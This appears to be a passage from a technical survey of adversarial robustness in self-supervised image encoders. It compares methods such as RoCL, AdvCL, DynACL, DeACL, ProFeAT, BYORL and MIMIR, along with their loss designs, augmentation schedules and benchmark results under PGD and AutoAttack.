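Yu and colleagues propose two changes to the loss. One weakens the pull of the attacked copy. They split the similarity between a clean view a and an attacked view b into two parts:

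sim(a, b) = α · s(a → b) + (1 − α) · s(b → a)

Both parts have the same value, but s(a → b) moves only a towards b during training, and s(b → a) moves only b towards a. The ordinary loss has α = 0.5. With a smaller α, most of the movement comes from the attacked features. Yu and colleagues start below 0.5 and raise α as the two views grow closer. When they set α to 1, so that only the clean features moved, the encoder collapsed, which supports their account of the harm. Values below 0.2 also lowered performance.

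The other change gives more weight to negatives that lie close to the image. This would push false negatives away hardest of all, so they also correct for them. If a share π of all images belongs to the same class as the current one, the distribution of true negatives is

p⁻ = (p − π p⁺) / (1 − π)

Here p is the distribution of all images, and p⁺ is the distribution of images in the same class. The method estimates p from the batch and p⁺ from the image's own views. It treats π as a hyperparameter because its value is unknown without labels.

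With both changes and a linear probe on CIFAR-10, RoCL's accuracy rose from 38.98% to 42.96% under PGD-20 and from 83.84% to 85.69% on clean images. AdvCL's rose from 51.00% to 52.65% under PGD-20 and from 81.35% to 83.15% on clean images. On CIFAR-100, RoCL gained about four points on both measures, while AdvCL gained 1.1 points under PGD-20 and 2.6 on clean images. After adversarial full fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, AdvCL's gain under PGD-20 shrank to 0.4 points. RoCL's figures should be read with some caution because much of its robustness to PGD-20 disappears under AutoAttack.

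An ablation on AdvCL suggests that correcting for false negatives does little by itself. With the extra weight on close negatives but no correction, AdvCL scored 51.61% under PGD-20 and 81.52% on clean images, slightly better than the unmodified method. With only the correction, it scored 50.01% and 76.93%, worse than the unmodified method. Only the combination gave a clear gain in robustness. AdvCL's pseudo-labels already group similar images, so it may gain less from the correction than RoCL does.

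### Robustness for the wrong task

The attack that Kim and colleagues designed for RoCL makes the network mistake one photograph for another, whereas a robustness test uses attacks that change the predicted class. If an attacker makes one cat look to the network like a different cat, the contrastive loss rises, but a classifier would still label the image a cat. Joint training nevertheless trains the network to resist such changes. A change that moves the image across the boundary between cats and dogs, however, may barely affect how well the network matches the image's two views.

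Ghofrani, Yaghouti and Jamshidi (2023), in *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective*, attacked adversarially pretrained encoders through the pretraining loss and separately through a classifier on top. Robustness to the attack on the pretraining loss did not carry over to classification.

They also compared three kinds of adversarial pretraining: contrastive, supervised contrastive and ordinary supervised. Adversarial full fine-tuning with labels greatly improved the contrastive encoder and hardly changed the other two. Extra training alone would presumably have helped all three, so the contrastive encoder seems to have lacked the information in the labels. However, the supervised encoders may simply have had less room to improve.

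The supervised encoder loses its lead on STL-10, which also fits this explanation, because it did not train for that task either. AdvCL's pseudo-labels bring only a small gain, which counts against the explanation, although these labels are k-means clusters of SimCLR features, a poor substitute for real classes.

### Opposite training settings

Self-supervised learning and adversarial training also work best with different settings. *Decoupled Adversarial Contrastive Learning* (Zhang et al.) compares the settings usually chosen for each with those used in the joint methods.

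| Setting | Self-supervised learning | Supervised adversarial training | RoCL and ACL | AdvCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 0.00001 | 0.0005 | 0.000001 | 0.0001 |
| Augmentation | Strong | Weak | Strong | Strong on clean images, weak on adversarial ones |
| Projection head | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Collapse prevention | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, which limits how closely a network fits its training images. Self-supervised learning needs little of it, because strong augmentation already has that effect. Adversarial training needs much more, because it is prone to robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack keeps rising on the training images while it falls on new ones. RoCL and ACL use a weight decay 500 times smaller than the usual value for adversarial training.

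Augmentation is harder to reconcile because SimCLR depends on strong distortions, whereas supervised training needs only a small shift and a horizontal flip, since the labels already specify what to learn. Contrastive learning also needs a projection head and protection against collapse, neither of which has a role in supervised training, where differing labels prevent collapse. A joint method has to use one objective's value for each setting or, like AdvCL, something in between.

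Zhang and colleagues tested all four settings in the adversarial stage of a two-stage method, and the choices typical of self-supervised learning lowered robustness every time. This shows that adversarial training works badly with those settings, but not how much of the joint methods' shortfall they cause. Zhang and colleagues concede that similar tuning might improve the joint methods too, and DynACL's gain from weakening ACL's augmentations supports this.

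### Fine detail that helps accuracy

A deeper form of the conflict would remain even with the best settings. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, distinguish two ways a classifier can fail on a slightly altered image. It can be too sensitive, changing its answer when the true class is the same, as with ordinary adversarial examples, or too invariant, keeping its answer when the true class has changed. In one of their examples, altering 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, but robust networks still classify it as a 3.

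For an image x, let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change that gives it a different true class. A network that resists all changes up to a budget above ε*(x) must give the same answer for two images of different classes. With a budget below ε*(x), the network can still fail on larger changes that don't alter the true class. No budget rules out both errors, because distance in pixels is a poor measure of how different two images look.

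Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated this on MNIST. One network had a proven accuracy of 87% under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. They altered digits within that limit until people read them differently. The network's labels matched people's on 60% of the images altered by a program and 12% of those altered by hand. Labels from their more robust networks matched people's less often.

A budget of 0.4 is more than twelve times the usual 8/255. A budget of 8/255 is too small to turn an image of a cat into one of a truck, and the conflict probably takes a milder form there. Some fine textures help to predict the class but are faint enough for an attacker to overwrite, so a robust network must give them up and lose some clean accuracy.

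Giving up fine detail may hurt contrastive learning more than supervised learning, since telling two photographs of cats apart takes finer detail than telling a cat from a truck. This is a conjecture, and there is some evidence against it. Çağatan and colleagues cite work in which fragile features were less useful to contrastive learning and other self-supervised methods. Supervised adversarial training must also give up fine detail, so the trade-off alone cannot explain why the joint methods do worse.

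### Clean and adversarial features inside the network

Ghofrani and colleagues also looked for the conflict layer by layer. They trained ResNet-50 encoders and used centered kernel alignment (CKA) to compare each layer's features for clean and attacked images. CKA is high when two sets of features arrange the same images in a similar pattern.

After ordinary training, the features for clean and adversarial inputs differed greatly, especially near the end of the network. Adversarial training made them much more alike, but in the contrastive encoder the similarity dropped in the middle layers. Adversarial full fine-tuning with labels reduced this drop and also improved robustness. The authors suggest that the drop may explain the contrastive encoder's lower robustness, but fine-tuning changes much else in the network, and no experiment tested the effect of removing only the drop.

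Their comparison of learning methods suggests that the two objectives are not fundamentally incompatible. With ordinary training, contrastive and supervised encoders had similar features only in the early layers, but after adversarial training their features were much more alike in all layers. Robust contrastive learning thus seems to lead towards much the same features as robust supervised learning, though it reaches them less reliably.

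### Is the conflict inherent?

The most direct test would compare the gradients of the two losses with respect to the network's weights. If the cosine of the angle between them is negative, a small gradient descent step on one loss raises the other. Researchers have measured this for supervised classifiers.

Xue, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training*, compared the gradient g꜀ of the loss on clean images with the gradient gₐ of the loss on adversarial images. They measured conflict as

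μ = ‖g꜀‖ · ‖gₐ‖ · (1 − cos(g꜀, gₐ))

In a simple model that distinguished handwritten ones from twos, as the perturbation budget increased, μ grew roughly with its square, and both clean and robust accuracy fell. The objectives also conflicted on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. But μ can rise because the gradients get longer, even if the angle between them stays the same, so a larger μ does not necessarily mean that their directions differ more.

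Waseda, Chang and Echizen (2024), in *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off*, measured the angle between the gradients of a classification loss and a loss that draws clean and adversarial features together, much like the smoothness loss in TRADES. The cosine stayed near zero, and the gradients opposed each other for over 40% of the parameters. The paper calls this a conflict, but two unrelated losses would disagree on about half of the parameters, so these losses seem closer to unrelated than opposed.

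They traced the conflict to the part of the loss that moves clean features towards adversarial ones, and removed it. This is the same as setting α to zero in Yu and colleagues' formula. They also tried separate batch normalization for clean and adversarial images, as in ACL. The results are for a WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10.

| Version | Cosine between gradients | Clean accuracy (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
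|---|---|---|---|
| Original loss | 0.03 | 86.25 | 41.17 |
| Clean features held still | 0.31 | 86.60 | 42.04 |
| Separate batch normalization | 0.01 | 87.13 | 47.31 |
| Both | 0.23 | 88.27 | 47.98 |

Separate normalization raised robust accuracy by six points but barely changed the angle between the gradients. Keeping the clean features fixed changed the angle far more, yet raised robust accuracy by less than a point. With a ResNet-18, fixing the clean features raised the cosine between the gradients from 0.06 to 0.68, but accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 46.50% to 45.21%. The angle between gradients is therefore a poor guide to robustness, even in supervised training.

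No one appears to have published such a measurement for a self-supervised loss and an adversarial one. *ExGrad* (2026), a study of how clean and adversarial updates interact, also deals with supervised classifiers. The conflict in joint training is therefore inferred from the fact that joint encoders score lower and that certain changes to the training raise their scores. Two losses can share an encoder without conflicting, since *Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (2026) describes a self-supervised and a supervised loss as reinforcing each other when they train the same encoder.

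The results suggest that much of the conflict comes from how researchers combined the objectives. If the objectives were fundamentally incompatible, 3SAT's small lead over supervised TRADES with a linear probe would be hard to explain. But 3SAT changed several things at once, including the negative pairs and the images it attacks, so its lead does not show which explanation of the conflict is right.

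## How strongly the training images are altered

Contrastive learning and adversarial training use different settings, and Luo and colleagues regard augmentation as the main reason ACL is less robust than supervised adversarial training. They tested this idea by training ACL at different augmentation strengths before designing DynACL.

### Why contrastive learning needs strong augmentation

A contrastive loss only pulls together views of the same photograph, but it can also group different photographs of cats. The usual explanation is that views of different photographs overlap. When the crops are tight enough, some crops from two cat photographs will look almost alike, such as two patches of grey fur. The encoder gives these crops nearly the same features, and the loss keeps each crop close to the other views of its own photograph. The two photographs therefore end up close together, and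 chains of such overlaps can link most of a class.

*An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning* (2025) varies the augmentation strength on CIFAR-10 and builds a graph whose edges join images with similar augmented views. When each crop kept at least 99% of the image, most images had no edges, and a linear classifier on the learned features reached only 25% accuracy. When the augmentation was too strong, accuracy was 29%, and 87.6% of the edges joined images of different classes. With ten equal classes, random edges would do so about 90% of the time, so at that strength the edges carried almost no information about class.

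### What it costs in robustness

ACL and RoCL use SimCLR's strong augmentations. Supervised adversarial training normally uses only flips and pad-and-crop, which shifts the picture by a few pixels by adding a border to the image and cutting out a window of the original size.

Luo and colleagues used maximum mean discrepancy to measure how far each set of augmentations moves the training images from the unaltered test images. The discrepancy is zero when two sets of images have the same distribution and grows as the distributions separate. It was about six times as large for ACL's augmentations as for those used in supervised training. This supports the objection by Fan and colleagues that ACL trains on attacks against distorted crops instead of ordinary photographs.

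A theorem in the paper's appendix makes a similar point. It bounds the loss on test images roughly as follows:

test loss ≤ γρ + robust training loss on augmented images + sampling error

Here ρ is the distance between the augmented and the original distribution, and γ is a penalty on how far an attacker may move the data. A larger ρ raises the upper bound on test loss but doesn't prove that the loss itself will rise, so the evidence for that has to come from the experiments.

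Strong augmentation can also make different classes indistinguishable. If two images of different classes differ by less than 16/255 at every pixel, an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can move each one halfway and arrive at the same image, which no classifier can label correctly for both. CIFAR-10 images of different classes always stay further apart than this under the supervised augmentations, but under ACL's augmentations the smallest distance between classes was close to zero. Some photographs contain a patch of pure black or white, and a tight crop of it gives the same blank square whatever the class.

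This second measurement, the minimum distance, is weak evidence of how much harm results, because it depends only on the single closest pair. Luo and colleagues made 50 random views of each training image, or 2.5 million in all, and a few blank squares among them would bring the minimum to zero.

They then varied the augmentation strength from s = 0, which leaves only the flip, to s = 1, the full set used in ACL. Weaker augmentation made ACL more robust and lowered its clean accuracy. The best compromise was s = 0.5, which reached 41.79% under AutoAttack, about four points better than ACL at full strength but well below the 46.23% of their supervised network.

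### DynACL: from strong to weak

No fixed strength closed the gap, so DynACL changes the strength during training. Early on, strong augmentation teaches the encoder which images belong together. Later, weak augmentation brings the training images closer to the test images. The strength at epoch t is

s(t) = 1 − ⌊t/K⌋ · K/T

where T is the total number of epochs, K is the number of epochs between changes, and the brackets round down to a whole number. Luo and colleagues use T = 1,000 and K = 50, so the strength falls by 0.05 every 50 epochs. At epoch 520, for example, t/K is 10.4, which rounds down to 10, and s = 1 − 10 · 0.05 = 0.5.

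DynACL also shifts weight from ACL's clean loss to its adversarial loss as the augmentation weakens:

L = (1 − w) · L_clean + (1 + w) · L_adv, with w = λ(1 − s)

With their setting of λ = 2/3, training proceeds as follows.

| Epochs | Strength s | Smallest crop (% of image area) | Chance of colour distortion (%) | Weight on clean loss | Weight on adversarial loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–49 | 1.00 | 10 | 80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
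| 500–549 | 0.50 | 55 | 40 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| 700–749 | 0.30 | 73 | 24 | 0.53 | 1.47 |
| 950–999 | 0.05 | 95.5 | 4 | 0.37 | 1.63 |

The colour distortions also become milder as s falls.

DynACL++ adds a short second stage to deal with the other mismatch, between telling images apart and telling classes apart. It has three steps:

1. Run k-means clustering on the features from the clean branch, and use each image's cluster as its pseudo-label.
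2. Freeze the adversarial branch and train a linear classifier on it for 10 epochs, using the pseudo-labels and clean images.
3. Unfreeze the encoder and train the whole network on the pseudo-labels with TRADES for 25 epochs.

Unlike AdvCL, DynACL++ needs no separate encoder to produce the pseudo-labels.

### How much the schedule helps

The table gives Luo and colleagues' linear-probe results with a ResNet-18. Each cell shows accuracy under AutoAttack, then clean accuracy.

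| Pretraining | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) | STL-10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised (Mądry-style) | 46.23 / 84.35 | 23.27 / 58.98 | 29.21 / 49.38 |
| ACL | 37.62 / 79.32 | 15.68 / 45.34 | 33.24 / 71.21 |
| DynACL | 45.04 / 77.41 | 19.25 / 45.73 | 46.59 / 69.67 |
| DynACL++ | 46.46 / 79.81 | 20.05 / 52.26 | 47.21 / 70.93 |

On CIFAR-10, DynACL++ is nearly nine points more robust than ACL. It is only 0.23 points more robust than the supervised network, and its clean accuracy is four and a half points lower. Its robustness is also below the 47.60% that Addepalli and colleagues measured for supervised TRADES. On CIFAR-100, it is three points behind even the Mądry-style network. Its large lead on STL-10 is due in large part to the dataset, which has 5,000 labelled training images and 100,000 unlabelled ones that only the label-free methods can use.

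The paper credits most of the improvement to the changing augmentation, but its ablations on CIFAR-10 suggest a more even split.

| Version | AutoAttack (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ACL | 37.62 | 79.32 |
| ACL with the pseudo-label stage | 43.24 | 77.40 |
| Schedule and reweighting (DynACL) | 45.04 | 77.41 |
| Schedule and pseudo-label stage, no reweighting | 44.81 | 77.83 |
| All three (DynACL++) | 46.46 | 79.81 |

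Once the pseudo-label stage is in place, the schedule adds about 1.6 points of robustness and the reweighting adds about the same amount again. The pseudo-label stage adds 5.6 points to ACL but only 1.4 to DynACL, so the stage and DynACL seem to fix some of the same problem. This may be because the stage, according to the paper's algorithm, trains on the original images without the contrastive augmentations, which would also narrow the gap between training and test images.

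Having a schedule matters much more than its exact shape. DynACL++ scored between 45.77% and 46.46% whether the strength changed every epoch or every 100 epochs, while a constant strength gave 40.76%. Stopping the decay at s = 0.3 lowered robustness by about half a point and raised clean accuracy by a third of a point. DynACL also borrows two techniques from BYOL, including the slowly updated copy of the encoder. Without them, it was just as robust (44.92%), but its clean accuracy was 1.7 points lower.

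The schedule adds almost no computation. On one graphics card, DynACL took 29.4 hours and DynACL++ took 30.3, compared with 32.7 for ACL and 105 for AdvCL. But the schedule doesn't seem to benefit from a larger network. When Addepalli and colleagues ran DynACL++ on a WideResNet-34-10, it reached 45.50% on CIFAR-10, no better than on the ResNet-18, while supervised TRADES rose by four points to 51.59%.

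DynACL's advantage over ACL nearly disappears after adversarial full fine-tuning, where DynACL scored 50.54%, ACL 49.46% and the supervised network 48.96%. With labels for 10% of CIFAR-10, DynACL++ scored 48.56% under AutoAttack and ACL scored 45.47%. With labels for 1%, the difference was 1.3 points.

### Opposite results in distillation

Distillation avoids the need for a schedule, at least in principle. It first trains an ordinary self-supervised encoder, the teacher, with all the augmentation that contrastive learning needs, then trains a second encoder, the student, to match the teacher's features and resist attacks. Since the teacher's features already group related images together, one would expect the student to do best with weak augmentation. DeACL supports this expectation, but ProFeAT contradicts it.

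In DeACL, Zhang and colleagues varied the augmentation of the student's clean and adversarial images separately, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Weak augmentation was pad-and-crop and flips, while strong augmentation was a set like SimCLR's plus solarization, which inverts the brightest pixels.

| Clean images | Adversarial images | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD-20 (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
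| Weak | Weak | 80.17 | 53.95 | 45.31 |
| Strong | Weak | 74.85 | 45.45 | 34.47 |
| Weak | Strong | 79.93 | 18.36 | 7.62 |
| Strong | Strong | 48.12 | 17.43 | 6.93 |

Strongly augmenting only the adversarial images destroyed nearly all the robustness but left clean accuracy almost unchanged. The student had evidently learned good features, so the task as a whole was not too hard for it. It may have been robust only on strongly augmented images, or the smoothness loss may have mostly measured the difference between two dissimilar views, with the attack adding little.

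ProFeAT builds on DeACL and adds a projection head, among other changes. Its strong augmentation is AutoAugment followed by pad-and-crop. AutoAugment applies operations such as rotations, colour shifts and contrast changes, which an automated search selected because they improve ordinary training. Addepalli and colleagues tried six pairings of teacher and student augmentations on CIFAR-100 with a WideResNet-34-10. "Separate draws" means the teacher and student saw different random versions of an image.

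| Teacher's images | Student's images | Clean accuracy (%) | GAMA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pad-and-crop | Pad-and-crop | 56.57 | 25.29 |
| Pad-and-crop | Pad-and-crop, separate draws | 56.95 | 25.39 |
| AutoAugment | Pad-and-crop | 57.28 | 26.14 |
| AutoAugment | AutoAugment | 60.76 | 27.21 |
| AutoAugment | AutoAugment, separate draws | 59.51 | 28.15 |
| Pad-and-crop | AutoAugment | 61.05 | 27.41 |

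Using AutoAugment for the student raised clean accuracy by about four and a half points and robust accuracy by about two. Addepalli and colleagues suggest that varied images lead to varied attacks, and that a student trained without labels needs more variety because its training task differs from classification. They used pad-and-crop for the teacher to keep the task manageable. This gained only 0.29 points of clean accuracy and 0.20 points of robust accuracy over using AutoAugment for both, not much more than the variation between repeated runs.

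### What could explain the difference

ProFeAT applies AutoAugment to both the student's clean and adversarial images, the setup that did worst in the DeACL experiment, so the choice of which images to augment can't explain why the results differ. The teacher's weak augmentation doesn't explain it either, since ProFeAT's student did nearly as well when the teacher's images also had AutoAugment.

The gain in robust accuracy does not require ProFeAT's other changes. When Addepalli and colleagues added only ProFeAT's new augmentation to DeACL, on CIFAR-100 with the larger network, robust accuracy rose from 24.66% to 27.13%. Clean accuracy stayed at about 52.9%, so the gain in clean accuracy seems to depend on the other changes.

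The dataset and the network probably can't account for the collapse. The complete ProFeAT method scored 47.02% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, the same dataset and network as in DeACL's experiment. DeACL with the same teacher scored 48.15%. The dataset and network may still affect whether AutoAugment helps. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, so extra variety should help more there, and a larger network can fit more varied images. ProFeAT's lead over DeACL is larger with the WideResNet on both datasets, but its projection head and new losses may also contribute to that lead. The experiments that isolate the augmentation all use CIFAR-100 and the WideResNet.

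Experiments in supervised adversarial training partly test whether a larger network prevents the harm from stronger augmentation. In *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training*, Addepalli, Jain and Babu (2022) replaced pad-and-crop and flips with AutoAugment on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy under GAMA fell from 50.00% to 48.11% on a ResNet-18 and from 55.58% to 53.99% on a WideResNet-34-10, so the larger network gave little protection. Clean accuracy was unchanged. They attribute the loss partly to the fact that attacks change pixels, so an attack on an image with altered colours differs from an attack on the original even when the two images have similar features. Training on simple and AutoAugmented copies together, with separate batch normalization for each, raised robust accuracy above the level reached with pad-and-crop and flips alone. Mixing augmentation strengths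 within a batch is therefore an alternative to changing the strength over time, as DynACL does.

The type of augmentation is therefore the most likely cause of DeACL's collapse. AutoAugment lowered supervised training's score by less than two points, whereas SimCLR's augmentations lowered DeACL's by 38. SimCLR's resized crop can enlarge a small part of the image to fill the frame, while AutoAugment followed by pad-and-crop keeps most of the image at roughly its original scale.

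Other work on supervised adversarial training also finds that the type of augmentation matters. In *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) got the best results from methods that combine or remove regions of images, provided they also averaged the network's weights over training. *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions* (2024) found that solarization harmed robustness when it was the only augmentation, but helped when it was one of many chosen at random. Solarization is one of several strong augmentations in DeACL, so it probably does not by itself explain the lower accuracy with strong augmentation. According to *AROID* (2023), variety helps adversarial training, but images that are too hard for the network to fit lower both clean and robust accuracy. DeACL's result with strong augmentation throughout fits that pattern, but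 the row with unchanged clean accuracy does not.

The two methods also weight the smoothness loss differently, at 2 in DeACL and 8 in ProFeAT. Zhang and colleagues found that, with weak augmentation, varying the weight from 1 to 5 changed accuracy under AutoAttack by only about four points, so the difference in weight is unlikely to explain a drop of 38 points. Neither paper compares SimCLR's augmentations with AutoAugment in the same distillation set-up, so the case against resized crops depends on ruling out other explanations.

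## Self-supervised tasks other than contrastive learning

If false negatives were the main reason joint training falls short, self-supervised tasks whose losses have no negatives should combine better with adversarial training. Researchers have tried several such tasks, from solving simple puzzles about an image to reconstructing its hidden parts.

### Rotation prediction and other puzzles

Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2019), in *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, kept the labels and added a self-supervised loss to ordinary adversarial training. Their network has two output layers on the same features. One predicts the class, and the other predicts whether the image has been turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. The loss is

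L = CE(y, p(x′)) + ½ · L_rot(x′)

Here x′ is the image after a 10-step PGD attack, CE is the cross-entropy on the class label, and L_rot is the cross-entropy of the rotation predictions, averaged over the four rotations of x′.

On CIFAR-10, the rotation loss raised accuracy under PGD-20 from 44.8% to 50.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 84.2% to 83.5%. The gain persisted under 100-step PGD and a gradient-free attack, though the test predates AutoAttack. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that predicting rotation makes the network attend to shape. For example, stripes alone may be enough to identify a zebra but not to tell which way up it is.

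The benefit was much smaller, at 1.22 points, over the stronger baseline TRADES. The attack used in training raised both the classification and rotation losses, but Hendrycks and colleagues found that attacking the rotation loss was optional and that most of the gain came from the rotation loss itself. *On visual self-supervision and its effect on model robustness* (2021) instead found that attacking both losses worked best. With either attack, a self-supervised loss can help adversarial training when labels show which features matter.

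AP-DPE, the puzzle-based method that scored only 16.07% under AutoAttack with a linear probe on CIFAR-10, pretrains without labels. *Adversarial Robustness* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2020) trained one shared network on three tasks: predicting rotations, putting shuffled patches in order (jigsaw), and choosing the right patch to fill a hole (Selfie). Each task has its own output network and its own attack, which raises that task's loss. A further term, log det(GᵀG), encourages diversity. The columns of G are the normalized gradients of the three losses with respect to the pixels, and the term reaches its maximum of zero when they are perpendicular. This is meant to make a change that fools one task less likely to fool the others.

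Gradient masking explains little of AP-DPE's low score, because Addepalli and colleagues report only 18.22% accuracy even under PGD-20. Clean accuracy was 78.30%, about the same as ACL's, so the features are informative but fragile. This is probably because AP-DPE learns to resist attacks on the puzzles, and an attacker can make the network classify a cat as a dog without changing the orientation it predicts for the image.

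AP-DPE's original results look far better because they follow adversarial full fine-tuning with labels. With this fine-tuning, pretraining on Selfie alone gained 3.83 points of robust accuracy over adversarial training from scratch. But Chen, Liu and colleagues themselves found that fine-tuning supplied most of the robustness and pretraining mainly saved time. The pretrained network reached its best robust accuracy after 46 to 50 epochs of fine-tuning, depending on the pretraining task, compared with 99 epochs of training from scratch.

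### Predicting the features of another view

BYOL, the basis of 3SAT, is closer to contrastive learning, since it also compares two augmented views of an image, though *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) classes it as negative-free. The online network looks at one view and predicts what its slowly updated copy, the target network, outputs for the other. The target's weights ξ follow the online network's weights θ:

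ξ ← τξ + (1 − τ)θ

with τ starting at 0.996 and rising to 1. The loss is 2 − 2 cos(q, z′), where q is the online prediction and z′ is the target's output.

In *Self-Supervised Adversarial Robustness for the Low-Label, High-Data Regime*, Gowal, Huang and colleagues (2021) turned this into an adversarial method called BYORL. The attack changes the online network's view to make q and z′ as different as possible, while the target network receives a clean view. The online network then learns to match the target's output despite the attack. They also considered passing both clean and attacked images through the online network and rewarding agreement between its two predictions. This made collapse more likely, because no attack can change the output of an encoder that gives the same output for every image.

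BYORL needs a strong attack during training. The table shows its CIFAR-10 results with different numbers of PGD steps. The test combines several strong attacks, much like AutoAttack.

| PGD steps in training | Robust accuracy (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.05 | 85.26 |
| 10 | 37.88 | 81.44 |
| 20 | 42.58 | 80.29 |
| 40 | 43.41 | 79.60 |

Gowal and colleagues conclude that robust self-supervised training is more prone to gradient masking than supervised adversarial training. The number of steps can't be the whole explanation, because ACL also trains with five steps and keeps far more of its robustness.

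BYORL was designed for cases with many images but few labels. The usual alternative is adversarial training on labels predicted by a classifier, as in ACL's test with 1% of the CIFAR-10 labels, but a classifier trained on only 500 images gets many of those labels wrong. BYORL uses labels only to train the linear layer. With 1% of the CIFAR-10 labels, it matched or beat the alternative using 10% to 20% of them. Its robust accuracy stopped improving at about 5% of the labels. With all the labels, it was a few points behind supervised adversarial training at the standard perturbation budget.

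On ImageNet, BYORL reached 65.27% clean accuracy and 43.83% robust accuracy against perturbations of up to 4/255, using a frozen ResNet-50 encoder four times the usual width and a linear layer trained on clean images. The best supervised robust accuracy that Gowal and colleagues cite is 47.00%. With 1% of the labels, BYORL's robust accuracy was still 31.99%.

### Many crops and cheaper attacks

Forty attack steps per update are expensive, and self-supervised methods often train for hundreds of epochs. EMP-SSL shortens training by taking many crops of each image, so that the encoder sees more in every epoch. It pulls the features of each crop towards the average over all crops of the same image. To prevent collapse, it also rewards a large value of

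R(Z) = ½ log det(I + c · ZZᵀ)

where Z holds the features and c is a constant. R is large when the features vary in many independent directions and small when they all lie along one.

*An Empirical Study of Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff and Training Efficiency in Self-Supervised Learning* trains its robust version by using PGD to attack each of 16 crops separately. Training took 30 epochs and 530 minutes on one graphics card, compared with 500 epochs and 934 minutes for an adversarial SimCLR.

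The paper's faster variant, CF-AMC-SSL, uses "free" adversarial training. Five-step PGD normally needs five backward passes to build the attack and a sixth to update the weights. Free training computes the gradients for the pixels and the weights in a single backward pass and updates both. It repeats each batch m times so that the attack can build up. With m = 3 and 10 epochs, the network made 30 passes over the data instead of 180, and training took 97 minutes.

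The robustness figures are less impressive. With a linear layer trained on clean images, robust EMP-SSL scored 8.95% under PGD-20 at 8/255, and SimCLR scored 1.97%. Training the linear layer on adversarial examples, as the paper does for its main comparisons, raised these to 28.49% and 16.81%. CF-AMC-SSL also beats the paper's supervised networks, but the best of these reached only 23.75% under PGD-20, about half of what other groups get from supervised training with a ResNet-18.

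Free training with m = 5 also raised SimCLR's accuracy under AutoAttack to 27.51%, from 12.57% with five-step PGD. CF-AMC-SSL reached 30.14% with the same m. Most of its lead over SimCLR with PGD therefore seems to come from free training, and only 2.6 points from using many crops and no negatives.

### Do negatives explain the gap?

The table compares frozen encoders on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. All were tested with AutoAttack except BYORL, which was tested with a similar set of attacks. BYORL uses a ResNet-34, and the others use a ResNet-18. Training the linear layer on adversarial examples usually adds a few points, and sometimes many more.

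| Method | Negatives | Linear layer trained on | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACL | Yes | Clean images | 77.88 | 39.13 |
| AdvCL | Yes | Clean images | 80.85 | 42.57 |
| SimCLR with free training | Yes | Adversarial images | 69.97 | 27.51 |
| AP-DPE | No | Clean images | 78.30 | 16.07 |
| CF-AMC-SSL | No | Adversarial images | 71.89 | 30.14 |
| BYORL | No | Adversarial images | 78.02 | 41.30 |
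| 3SAT | No | Clean images | 89.14 | 49.73 |
| Supervised TRADES | – | Clean images | 83.74 | 47.60 |

Removing negative examples doesn't consistently help. BYORL does only about as well as ACL and AdvCL, even though it uses a larger network and a more favourable linear layer, so the conflict isn't specific to contrastive learning.

BYORL and 3SAT both build on BYOL, but their robust accuracies differ by more than eight points. One difference is that BYORL attacks heavily augmented views, while 3SAT attacks the original photographs. AdvCL gained nearly seven points by switching from augmented views to originals, so the choice of images to attack may well matter more than the use of negatives. Colour distortion is probably not the main problem, since reducing it from BYORL's default strength gained only 0.34 points. The tight crops may explain more of the gap, although 3SAT differs from BYORL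 in other ways too.

### Reconstructing hidden patches

Masked image modelling avoids several of these difficulties. It divides an image into patches, hides most of them, and trains an encoder and a decoder to fill in the missing pixels. In MAE, a widely used version, the encoder is a vision transformer that receives only a quarter of the patches. The task uses no negatives and needs little augmentation beyond crops and flips. Collapse isn't a danger either, because a decoder can't rebuild different pictures from identical features.

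Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *MIMIR*, made this task adversarial. Their attack changes the visible patches to increase the reconstruction error, and the network learns to reconstruct the clean image from the attacked patches. The loss is

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · I(x + δ, z)

where x̂ is the reconstruction, z is the encoder's output and I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Rebuilding the clean image requires z to keep information about x, so the penalty should mostly remove information about the perturbation δ. This argument treats x and δ as independent, which is doubtful for an attack computed from the image itself.

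After pretraining, Xu and colleagues discard the decoder, add a classifier and fine-tune the whole network adversarially with labels. The table gives their ImageNet results for a small vision transformer (ViT-S) at a perturbation budget of 4/255. Every row uses 100 epochs of fine-tuning with a one-step attack.

| Pretraining | Clean accuracy (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.02 | 31.40 |
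| Ordinary supervised | 67.04 | 33.70 |
| MAE, no attack | 69.98 | 35.64 |
| MIMIR | 71.02 | 37.22 |

Ordinary masked pretraining provides most of the gain, and the attack and the penalty together add about 1.6 points. When fine-tuning used a two-step attack, MIMIR scored 38.16% with the penalty and 36.90% without it. Stronger and longer fine-tuning raised MIMIR's score to 46.10%, a much larger improvement.

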